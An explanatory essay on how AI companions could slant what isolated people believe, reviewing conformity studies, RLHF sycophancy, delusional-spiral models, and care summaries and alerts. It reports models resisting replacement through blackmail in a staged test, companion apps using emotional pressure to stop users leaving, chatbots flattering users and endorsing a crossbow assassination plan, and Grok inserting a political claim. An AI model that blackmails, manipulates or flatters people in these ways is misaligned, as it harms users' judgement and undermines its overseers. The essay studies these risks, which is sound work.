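A single dissenter can make people much less likely to conform. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. When they judged alone, they almost never got it wrong. When the other group members, who all worked for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, participants agreed with it about a third of the time. If one other person gave the right answer, that fell to 5–10%. A partner who gave a different wrong answer also helped, so part of the benefit came from seeing that someone could disagree.

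The basic finding has held up much better than most psychology findings from the same period. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland in 2023 and again found that people followed the majority's wrong answers about 33% of the time.

Asch also tried taking the partner away. When the partner joined the majority partway through, participants' errors rose to 28.5%, nearly as high as if they had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner made an excuse and left the room. So if Dora's daughter stops calling, Dora may keep some confidence in her own judgement for a while. She would probably lose more of it if her daughter began repeating what the companion says, perhaps because the companion had persuaded her daughter too.

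There are two good reasons not to apply the figures directly to a companion. First, the pressure in Asch's experiments depended on how many people disagreed with the subject. A single opponent hardly swayed anyone, two led people to the wrong answer 13.6% of the time, and three did so 31.8% of the time. A companion is one voice, so by this measure its pressure should be slight. Second, Asch recorded what people said aloud in front of strangers, and some went along with the group while privately knowing better. Dora is at her kitchen table, with no group to embarrass her into agreeing.

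But a companion can tell her what a crowd thinks. The soldiers in the army's conformity test copied the answers of men they heard only on tape. If the companion says that all her neighbours support ending the evening bus, she may feel some of the same pressure, and she has no line on a card to check the claim against. A neighbour who told her he opposed the plan would give her his reasons and show her that her neighbours aren't unanimous.

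### A second source that nobody uses

A large experiment in China shows that a person may have a second source of information and ignore it. The mathematical models in the previous section assume that she hears it.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang offered university students in Beijing a free tool for accessing the uncensored internet and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Nearly half of the students offered the tool never activated it. Those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites that the government blocks. Free access alone therefore did little to change what students knew or believed.

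For four months, some students could also earn money in quizzes whose answers were in foreign news reports. This encouraged them to start reading foreign news, and they kept reading it after the payments stopped. They learned about events that Chinese media had left out, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. Little of what they learned reached their roommates.

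The students had probably never had a reason to think the blocked sites were worth their time. It is hard to judge what you are missing from a newspaper you have never read. They had not been refusing to learn what was on the sites, since a temporary push was enough to create a lasting habit.

People who lack a second source need a different remedy from people who don't want one. If Dora is too deaf to use the telephone, she needs a device that shows her daughter's words as text. If the telephone works but she doesn't think to ask her daughter about the bus plan, another device won't help. She needs a reason to ask, and someone other than the companion may have to give it to her. A town that installed a telephone beside every companion could truthfully claim that every resident has a second source even if few use it.

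After two days of hearing almost nothing, the men in the army's cubicles asked to hear more of a message they disagreed with, while the Beijing students, who had plenty of entertainment and friends, ignored free access to the world's news. A companion that fills Dora's day with pleasant talk could make her more like the students. She would be just as isolated from people, but she would feel less need to look for anyone else to listen to. No experiment has tested this, and the students differed from the soldiers in almost every other way.

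### Loneliness over decades

Loneliness can last most of a lifetime, much longer than days in a dark room or years in a prison camp. *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife* (Bierwiaczonek, Fluit and colleagues, 2024) used surveys that had followed 2,215 Norwegians since adolescence. People who had been lonelier as teenagers, or whose loneliness had grown over the years, were more inclined in midlife to see conspiracies behind events.

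The study followed the same people for decades, so participants reported their teenage loneliness at the time and did not have to remember it later. But the early surveys did not measure conspiracist belief, so the researchers could not tell whether teenagers who were already suspicious had found it harder to make friends. Bullying or poor mental health could also lead to both loneliness and distrust.

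The study measured loneliness, not isolation or how many sources people had. A lonely person may spend hours a day reading what strangers write online, and may find a conspiracist community there that offers company as well as beliefs. So the link could come from a wish to belong as much as from having no one to object. In either case, a distrustful person might be slow to believe a companion that the town supplies, and quick to believe one that echoes their suspicions.

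### How the evidence adds up

The table separates being alone from having one source, and shows which way each body of evidence points.

| Evidence | Alone? | One source? | Stronger influence on isolated people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGill students | Yes, about a day | Yes | Yes, on an unfamiliar subject |
| Suedfeld | Yes, a day | Yes | Yes, but with a wide margin of error |
| Myers and colleagues | Yes, up to four days | Yes | Not overall; yes when men missed the purpose, and only during isolation |
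| Prisoners in Korea | Mostly not | Nearly | Much compliance, little lasting conversion |
| Asch | No | No | Not tested; one dissenter greatly reduced conformity |
| Chen and Yang | No | Largely, by habit | Not tested; a second source mattered only when students used it |
| Norwegian survey | Not measured | Not measured | Lonelier people were more conspiracist, cause unknown |

The best evidence for a stronger effect on isolated people comes from Suedfeld's experiment and the army's word-pairing test. In both, people had no strong opinion to defend and the researchers hid their purpose. Both conditions would also hold when a companion chooses news items about a subject such as a new bus plan. Neither experiment gives reason to think isolation would make Dora abandon a firm conviction.

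The army's propaganda test and the experience of the Korean prisoners are evidence against a general effect of isolation on beliefs. People who recognized an attempt to change their minds often resisted it, whether they were alone or surrounded by others. The prisoners' experience is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because fear and hunger affected them as well as controlled information, and they probably never believed much of what they professed.

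The dark-room studies are too old and too small to give a usable estimate for a person at home, and the Norwegian survey cannot show what caused the beliefs it measured. Asch and the Beijing experiment are more reliable, but they tested the value of another voice rather than the effect of being alone. They make it more likely that Dora's neighbour could protect her from a slanted companion, if the two of them talk about what it tells her.

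## Where would a companion's slant come from?

The earlier examples were about how far Dora's operator could succeed in misleading her if it had a reason to. Real companions could become slanted in at least four ways. Training can teach a model to agree with its user, a company can profit from keeping people talking, an owner or a government can give political instructions, and a model might develop aims of its own. Researchers have thoroughly documented models' tendency to agree with users and the tricks some apps use to prolong conversations. There is one famous public example of political instructions. The idea that a companion might pursue its own aims is still mostly conjecture.

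### Why training rewards agreement

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model into a good assistant. They show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. A second program, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to score any reply. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that score higher.

If people like agreement slightly more than correction, the reward model learns that too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In a simplified version of their analysis, the model answers a user's mistake by either agreeing or correcting it, and nothing else about the reply matters:

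*new odds of agreeing = old odds × (a / (1 − a))^β*

Here *a* is the share of comparisons in which people choose the agreeing reply, and *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the model starts by agreeing with 30% of mistakes, and people prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time. After training with a *β* of 1, it agrees with 39% of mistakes. With a *β* of 5, it agrees with 76%, even though people still prefer the agreeing reply only 60% of the time.

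Real replies differ in many other ways, such as clarity and accuracy, so agreement becomes more common only if agreeing replies make up a larger share of the highest-scoring replies than of all replies. There is also almost no agreement to amplify if a model is already certain to correct a particular mistake. But in computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed behaviour in every set-up they tried.

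In early 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o call users geniuses and, as Kuhn recounts in *Artificial empathy*, praise even the supposed invention of a perpetual-motion machine. Users found this unsettling, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term signs of approval. That flattery was too crude to last, but a companion that takes Dora's side just a little too often would give nobody a reason to complain.

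### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong every time, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Across all the test questions, which also covered everyday advice and harmful plans, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

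The researchers then tested the effects on 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. One version of the AI endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of it. On a 7-point scale, people who used the flattering version felt about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in a quarrel, 50% of those who received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

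Participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair", and the effects were stronger in people who thought their adviser was objective. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a person had written the advice changed how much it affected their judgement of the quarrel.

Flattery of this kind could further isolate someone with few contacts. If Dora complains that her daughter never visits and the companion agrees that this is unfair, Dora may put off the call that would have settled things. The flattering replies in the experiments were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Dora could lose her daughter as a second source without the operator intending it.

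Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that criticised the user, so part of the difference between the two groups' results may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. The study had no group without an AI and no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval.

The results of Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) are the best reason to doubt that ordinary flattery distorts judgement. In the study, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked with a chatbot or decided alone.

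The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking with it than participants who had decided alone. Telling the chatbot to flatter more shrank this effect, but people still didn't end up further apart than they would have without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

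Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering reply contains facts and objections the person hadn't considered. The ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. They also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models didn't change political attitudes, although more extreme versions sometimes did.

Both sets of results can be right. A chatbot can tell someone a great deal about investments, but in a quarrel it usually has only the user's side and can add little except an opinion. On this reading, Dora's companion would be more likely to correct her about the bus plan than about her daughter's feelings. Guessing games may fall between these two cases. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence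 that AI can make people more inclined to look only for support for their first guess.

The experiments also seem to give conflicting results on whether people want flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred an AI that supported them to one that criticised them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like approval up to a point, and ordinary chatbots are already near that point. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

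### An ideal reasoner and a chatbot that agrees

None of these experiments lasted for months, and a long relationship allows a feedback loop that one conversation does not. Dora voices a worry, the companion confirms it, and next time she voices it with more confidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of this loop. Applied to Dora's question about whether her daughter would rather she didn't call, each round of their model has four steps:

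1. Dora states an opinion at random, in proportion to her confidence. If she is 60% sure that her calls are unwelcome, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts about the matter. Each fact points towards the truth 60% of the time.
3. With probability *π*, the chatbot flatters her, which means it reports whatever best supports the opinion she just gave, even if it has to invent something. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
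4. Dora updates her belief by Bayes' rule. She assumes that the chatbot always picks a fact at random.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of flattery. The user starts out 50% sure of a claim, and each report multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of something false once she has heard twelve more reports for it than against it. They call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

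Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They became measurably more common when the chatbot flattered users in only 10% of rounds. When it flattered them in every round, half became convinced of the false answer, because nothing the chatbot told them depended on the truth. A chatbot that made up random reports caused fewer spirals than one that flattered equally often, so the feedback loop itself causes some of the spirals. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate the real rate of flattery at 50–70%, based on tests of leading models.

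The chatbot in this model would have made the same user just as sure of the opposite belief if her first few remarks had leaned that way, and it has no goal of persuading anyone.

Chandra and colleagues also tried two remedies. Forcing the chatbot to report only true facts reduced the spirals but didn't end them, because it could still select which facts to mention. Making the user suspicious helped more. This user didn't know how often the chatbot flattered, so she estimated the rate from its replies. When the true rate was between 10% and 50%, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to discount it. With both remedies together, spirals were rare but still became more common as flattery increased. Selected truths misled the suspicious user more often than made-up facts did, probably because they are harder to recognise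 as flattery.

Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, nobody should be surprised when real people are. But an ideal reasoner isn't necessarily the safest user, because she adjusts her beliefs a little after every report, as she should if the reports are honest. A stubborn user who ignores weak evidence reasons worse but would be harder for the chatbot to mislead.

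The simulated user also learns about the subject only from the chatbot, for up to 100 rounds. That is unrealistic for most people, but it fairly describes Dora if the companion is her sole mediator.

### Reported delusions and a plot against the Queen

The model was a response to reports of people developing strange beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, according to New York Times reporting that Chandra and colleagues summarise. Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. A group called the Human Line Project has collected almost 300 such cases, and press reports link serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

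These reports can't show how often chatbots cause delusions. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and among that many people some would develop delusions even without using a chatbot. Other cases never reach a newspaper or a campaign group, so the total could also be higher than 300. The cause is also hard to identify in individual cases. Torres, for example, was already taking ketamine, which can itself make the world feel unreal.

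Torres had a family but lost contact with them during his conversations with the chatbot, so his isolation was partly a result of its influence. Both men came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept talking to them, which suggests that suspicion helps real people less than it helps an ideal reasoner.

In the best-known violent case, a Replika user named Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It was Christmas Day 2021, and he was 19. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it encouraged him when he talked about his plan.

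Chail's motive predated the companion. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians, and he had looked for a job that would bring him close to the royal family before he began talking to Sarai. He was also psychotic by the time of the attack. A friend who heard the plan might have argued with him or called the police, but Sarai did neither. It is impossible to know whether he would have gone to Windsor without its approval. The case is much stronger evidence that a companion can endorse a dangerous plan than that it can create one.

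### Companies that profit from longer conversations

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extra features, so their makers have a reason to keep people talking. The clearest evidence that this incentive affects what companions say comes from how they respond when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply.

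Two coders judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to stop the user leaving. They found it in 118 of PolyBuzz's 200 replies, 114 of Talkie's, 62 of Replika's, 53 of Character.ai's and 27 of Chai's, or 37.4% across these five apps. They found none in replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, which brings the overall figure down to 31%. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit.

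To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The AI's reply to the goodbye varied at random, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages from the user, on average | Further time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
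| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

When the AI hinted at something more, people sent about 16 times as many messages as they did after the friendly farewell, but they stayed less than a minute and a half longer. Curiosity kept them there, while some of the extra messages prompted by the other tactics came from annoyance. Many people were being polite, and enjoyment wasn't what made people stay. Three-quarters of those whose later messages the researchers examined said again that they wanted to go.

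The hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't depend on a bond. The hint also carried little risk for the company. In a further experiment, people who read the pleading or grabbing replies were much more likely than those who read a neutral reply to say they would stop using the app, but people who read the hint were no more likely to say so. Competition might therefore lead companies to drop the pleading and grabbing replies and keep the hint, which was the most effective tactic.

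The audit cannot show that anyone designed these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from training for engagement, developers' instructions or an unplanned effect of training. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might write clingy replies when asked to play a lover. The audit found no such replies from Flourish, which fits a commercial explanation, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in subject and style.

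A companion can also keep someone talking without changing her beliefs. The same incentive could lead an operator to slant family messages, as in the earlier example, but no audit has shown a companion doing this. The incentive also depends on the contract. If Dora's town pays a firm a fixed fee for each resident, the firm gains little from longer chats unless the town considers hours of use when deciding whether to renew.

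### Instructions from an owner or a government

Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can change what it tells every user at once. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed genocide of white people in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Musk had spread the same story, as Kuhn points out. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and said the change had broken its rules.

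The episode is good evidence that a small edit can insert a political claim into a widely used product. It doesn't establish that Musk ordered the edit or that anyone believed the claim. People noticed quickly because Grok answers many questions in public, on the social network X, and because the claims had nothing to do with what users had asked. If Dora's companion chose slightly more favourable news about the town council, the slant would be harder to notice, because only Dora would hear it and it would be relevant to what she had asked.

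A slant can also come from the country where a model was made. E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* describes asking models why the United States supports Israel. Answers from American models emphasized shared democratic values and Iran's influence, those from European models arms sales and aid, and those from Chinese models the American wish to remain dominant. The essay gives no data and doesn't identify the models. It also doesn't say how many times each was asked, which matters because a model's answer to the same question can vary each time.

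A careful comparison would ask each model the same questions many times and in several languages. Even then, a stable difference wouldn't prove that a government had given instructions, since models may reflect the newspapers and websites they were trained on. Some instructions are public, such as China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which require public services to uphold "core socialist values". Developers there therefore have to shape political answers, whatever the training text contained.

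The essay then describes a hypothetical Russian companion that offers emotional support while presenting the war in Ukraine as self-defence. It gives no example of a state doing this. But the persuasion experiments described earlier make it easy to believe that such a companion could be built, because the researchers did little more than tell an ordinary model which position to argue. It is less clear whether the companion could attract and keep users, and whether they would tolerate its politics.

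### Aims of the model's own

A model might also slant what it says for reasons that neither its operator nor its user gave it. For companions, the aim people discuss most is staying in use. A companion with this aim could discourage Dora from cancelling it, or make her neighbour seem less reliable than he is.

Some replies in De Freitas and colleagues' audit sound as if the companion wants to survive, but they are poor evidence that it does. In one, the companion told the user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" and begged them not to leave. If training rewards replies after which people keep talking, pleading replies become more common for the same reason that agreeing ones do, even if the model doesn't represent its own future at all. Training on fiction about lonely robots could have the same effect.

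Behaviour that adapts to obstacles would be better evidence of an aim. We would expect a model with an aim to pursue it in different situations and by different means, including where training never rewarded it and the operator has forbidden it. Anthropic reported behaviour closer to this in 2025. In a staged office scenario, models from several companies learned from emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many threatened to reveal the affair to stop the replacement.

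The researchers designed that scenario to make blackmail an obvious way out, and the models were working as office agents with email access. The experiment shows that current training doesn't reliably rule out such behaviour, but it doesn't estimate how often a companion would slant a weather report, a news summary or a daughter's letter in order to stay in use. Users have campaigned to keep companions they were fond of, but a model can benefit from that loyalty without having tried to create it.

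### Pushing people apart or all one way

| Source of the slant | What researchers or users have observed | What remains conjecture | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | Models endorse users more than people do, and flattering advice makes people surer that they were right | That flattery causes delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well | Towards whatever each user already thinks |
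| Commercial interest | Some apps put pressure on users who say goodbye, and people stay longer | That companies slant news or family messages to gain time | Towards more use |
| Political instruction | Changed instructions made Grok repeat a political claim | That owners or states have changed opinions through companions | Towards the owner's view |
| The model's own aims | Models in staged tests acted to avoid replacement | That a companion misleads its user in order to stay in use | Unknown, perhaps towards continued use |

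Flattery differs from other sources of slant because its direction depends on the user. Suppose 50 residents rate the plan to stop the evening bus at 47 out of 100 and another 50 rate it at 53. If flattery moves each resident 5 points further in the direction they already lean, the two groups end up at 42 and 58. The average is still 50, and half the residents still oppose the plan. If the operator instead tells every companion to argue for the plan, and this also moves each resident 5 points, the groups end up at 52 and 58, so all 100 residents support it.

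So political instruction is more dangerous to a town than flattery of the same strength. For Dora alone, flattery could be more dangerous, because it starts from something she half believes and she has little reason to resist a companion that agrees with her. The soldiers who recognised an attempt to change their minds often resisted it. Flattery can also push many people the same way if they already share a worry. If most of the town's isolated residents suspect that the care service wants to be rid of them, companions that agree with each of them will strengthen that suspicion in them all.

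The four sources can also combine. A company that trains its companion on how long people keep talking may teach it both to flatter users and to plead with them to stay when they say goodbye. A government could save effort by having companions agree warmly with users who already like its policies and change the subject with everyone else.

### Does it matter whether anyone intended it?

Blame depends heavily on intent. An operator that tells its companion to discourage calls from relatives is more to blame than one whose software summarises letters badly by accident. An operator that learns of an accidental slant and leaves it in place because usage has gone up falls between the two.

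A companion's slant affects Dora's beliefs in the same way whether or not anyone intended it, as long as the words are the same. If she hears only the weary remarks from her daughter's letter, they mislead her just as much whether the operator ordered the selection, the software picked remarks that matched her own worries, or the software had an unnoticed bias towards bad news. She can't see why the remarks were selected, so the reason can't change how she weighs them.

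Intent can still affect what Dora hears next. Someone who wants her to stop calling can try a new approach when the first one fails, and can wait for an evening when she is tired. An accidental slant doesn't adapt this way, but it may last longer because the people who run the companion don't know it's there.

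## How could its reports change the way others see the person?

Dora's companion also influences people who never talk to it. Her daughter, her care worker and the town form opinions of her partly from its reports, and she can't correct mistakes in reports she doesn't see. If all her contact with them goes through the companion, they have almost no other information about her.

These reports can alert carers when someone is in danger. In South Korea, a woman told her Hyodol doll that she wanted to die. Her care team learned of this through the system, and she saw a psychiatrist. A social worker who visited once a month might have come on a better day and missed the problem. The country recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, according to Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026). In these cases, someone dies alone and nobody finds out for an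 extended period. Some of the devices that Korean authorities now hand out are meant to detect signs of such deaths.

If an AI companion doesn't report what a person confesses to it, other people may never learn of it. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg. ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line to her, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told the station that someone who intends to die needs to reach a person trained to assess that risk.

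Reports could also reveal slow changes. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults* summarises a comment on dementia in which Julian De Freitas suggests that companions could log sleep, recurring agitation and shifts in a person's language. A daughter who phones once a week could easily miss such changes. But people whose memory is failing are also less able to dispute what a companion records about them.

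### From Dora's kitchen to the Friday report

Before anyone reads a companion's report, the device records audio, software draws inferences from it, a language model shortens the result, and a filter selects what to send. Suppose each of these steps introduces an error in the same week.

| Step | What happened | What the system made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | On Monday the neighbour dropped in and said he had eaten nothing all day | It stored the remark as Dora's |
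| Inference | On Wednesday Dora hardly spoke because she was listening to a long concert | It scored her mood as low |
| Summary | She said she didn't want anyone there on Thursday, when she was washing her hair | "Does not want visitors" |
| Sending | She complained about her knee every day, and it was getting worse | It left out the knee, which had been in every report for a month |

On Friday the care worker reads this report on Dora: "Eating little. Low mood. Does not want visitors." All three statements are wrong, and the report leaves out the one thing Dora would have wanted her to know.

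The three errors are unrelated, but together they look like depression. They become even more convincing when a language model combines them into a smooth sentence, such as "Dora seems withdrawn and is eating little." The care worker may think each sign supports the others, even though one came from a neighbour's empty stomach and another from a concert.

She can't see the software's level of confidence in any of this. Speech recognition programs can usually estimate the chance that they misheard a word, but a three-line summary has no room for these estimates. She also can't see what the filter removed. If she had the recordings, she could check the three statements in a few minutes, but she would have to listen to most of the week's audio to discover that the knee was missing. Financial Times' *AI dolls offer companionship to the elderly* quotes a social worker in Seoul who already finds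 that the Hyodol dolls produce a lot of data to go through. Few people in her position would have time to look for omissions.

### How summaries change a person's record

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is the best test of whether AI summaries change how an older person is portrayed. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London, whose average age was 82, and made a second version of each, changing only the gender. For example, "Mrs Smith", who cannot get around her flat unaided, became "Mr Smith" with the same difficulty. Four language models summarised both versions at six different lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Since each pair described the same needs, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the models.

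Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike on every measure. Google's Gemma did not.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Times used about women | Times used about men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

The overall gap is modest, with about 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health for men. Some pairs differ much more. Gemma described one 84-year-old man as living alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. In the version about a woman, it wrote that "despite her limitations" she was independent and could look after herself. A care manager with one place to offer would probably give it to the man.

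Gemma rarely invented anything in its summaries. Rickman searched all the models' summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original records and found only 18 cases in about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma mostly left out the women's illnesses or described them vaguely. For example, where a man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid, the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Someone who checked each sentence of such a summary against the record would find nothing false.

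Rickman did not test whether care managers give women less help after reading these summaries. The two newer models were small ones from 2024, so a current product could be better or worse. The clean result for Llama 3 is encouraging, but Rickman cites other work in which the same model showed more gender bias when it summarised Wikipedia text, so a model that is fair in one task may be biased in another. A 2025 review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, covers 16 studies that looked for gender bias. Nearly all of them found it, though many tested older models.

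Social workers in Britain already use AI to write up their conversations with clients. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, studied these tools in a report called *Scribe and Prejudice*. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). The report counted 85 local authorities that use the tools, according to the charity CARE (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* notes that many social workers like them because they save time. Parker (2026), writing for the institute in *Scribe and prejudice?*, says they could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care.

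Social Work Today reports that one social worker told researchers a tool's summary had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had said nothing of the kind. An interview study can't establish how often such errors happen, but this one shows that they can be serious. The social worker who caught the error had been in the room. Dora's care worker wasn't in the kitchen on Wednesday, so a similar error about Dora would look like any other line in the report.

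The usual remedy is to have a human check the text. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) studied attitudes to these tools in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*. Slides on the results from York Law School's Administrative Fairness Lab show that people are fairly happy with an AI note-taker as long as a human checks its output. But a checker who has only the summary can correct its grammar and little else. Even social workers who attend the meetings differ widely on what checking involves, according to an extract from the report on the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* page.

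### The arithmetic of alerts

An alert, the shortest kind of report, warns that a person may be in danger, and the reader has to decide whether to act. How worried the reader should be depends on both how rare the danger is and how good the detector is.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people with companions, 100 are in crisis in a given week. A crisis detector correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

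| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not in crisis | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are right, or about 15%. In general:

*share of alerts that are right = (r × c) / (r × c + (1 − r) × w)*

Here *r* is the share of people in crisis, *c* is the share of those people the detector flags, and *w* is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. Cutting *w* from 5% to 1% would reduce false alerts from 495 to 99, and nearly half of all alerts would then be correct.

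An alert that is right 15% of the time is still useful. It means the person's chance of being in crisis is 15% rather than 1%, which is a good reason to telephone. It becomes a problem if a reader takes it to mean that the person is suicidal and writes that in her file, or if a worker skips the next call after six false alarms in a row.

False alerts also accumulate. If the detector assesses each person weekly and its errors are independent, 93% of people who are never in crisis will set it off at least once in a year. In practice, the errors would probably recur for the same people, such as a man who likes to joke about his own funeral. Fewer people would then have a false alert on record, but those who did would have many, which would look like strong evidence of a crisis to anyone who didn't know what had caused them.

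Human reviewers can filter out false alerts, but they may also dismiss true ones. Suppose they throw out 90% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones. About 81 true alerts and 50 false ones remain, so most are now right, but the number of people in crisis whom nobody hears about has risen from 10 to 19.

Missed problems may harm an isolated person more than they would others. Dora's care worker visits only if the report gives her a reason to, so after a week without an alert, Dora seems fine. Before the town bought the companion, the care worker might have dropped in anyway. Miss rates can also differ widely between groups, which an average doesn't show. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes programs trained to detect anorexia from social media posts that missed women many times more often than men.

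### Chatbots that alert parents, friends or the police

Companies that run general chatbots have begun to send alerts too. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's and warns them of signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm. In 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager over violent threats, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

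For adults the arrangement is voluntary. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name one other adult, who has to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that seems serious, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small, trained team then reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up, which doesn't quote the chat.

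This design deals with two of the problems in Dora's Friday report, since the user knows about the alert and a person has looked at the conversation. But the contact learns very little from the notice. OpenAI concedes that it may not reflect exactly what the user is going through, and the contact can't tell from the notice alone whether it does. A daughter named as the contact can call and find out. The system can't send an alert for someone who has nobody to name, and such people are among those who need one most.

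An outside test suggests that parents seldom receive these alerts. In 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT 450 prompts about teenage safety and received two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings. Not every prompt necessarily called for an alert, because a prompt can test safety without giving a parent reason for alarm. Some of the test accounts were also set up for fictional 17-year-olds with no linked parent, so they couldn't have triggered an alert, according to the group's own report, *ChatGPT for Teens*. Many real teenagers may also have no linked parent, since a parent has to create an account and link it before receiving alerts.

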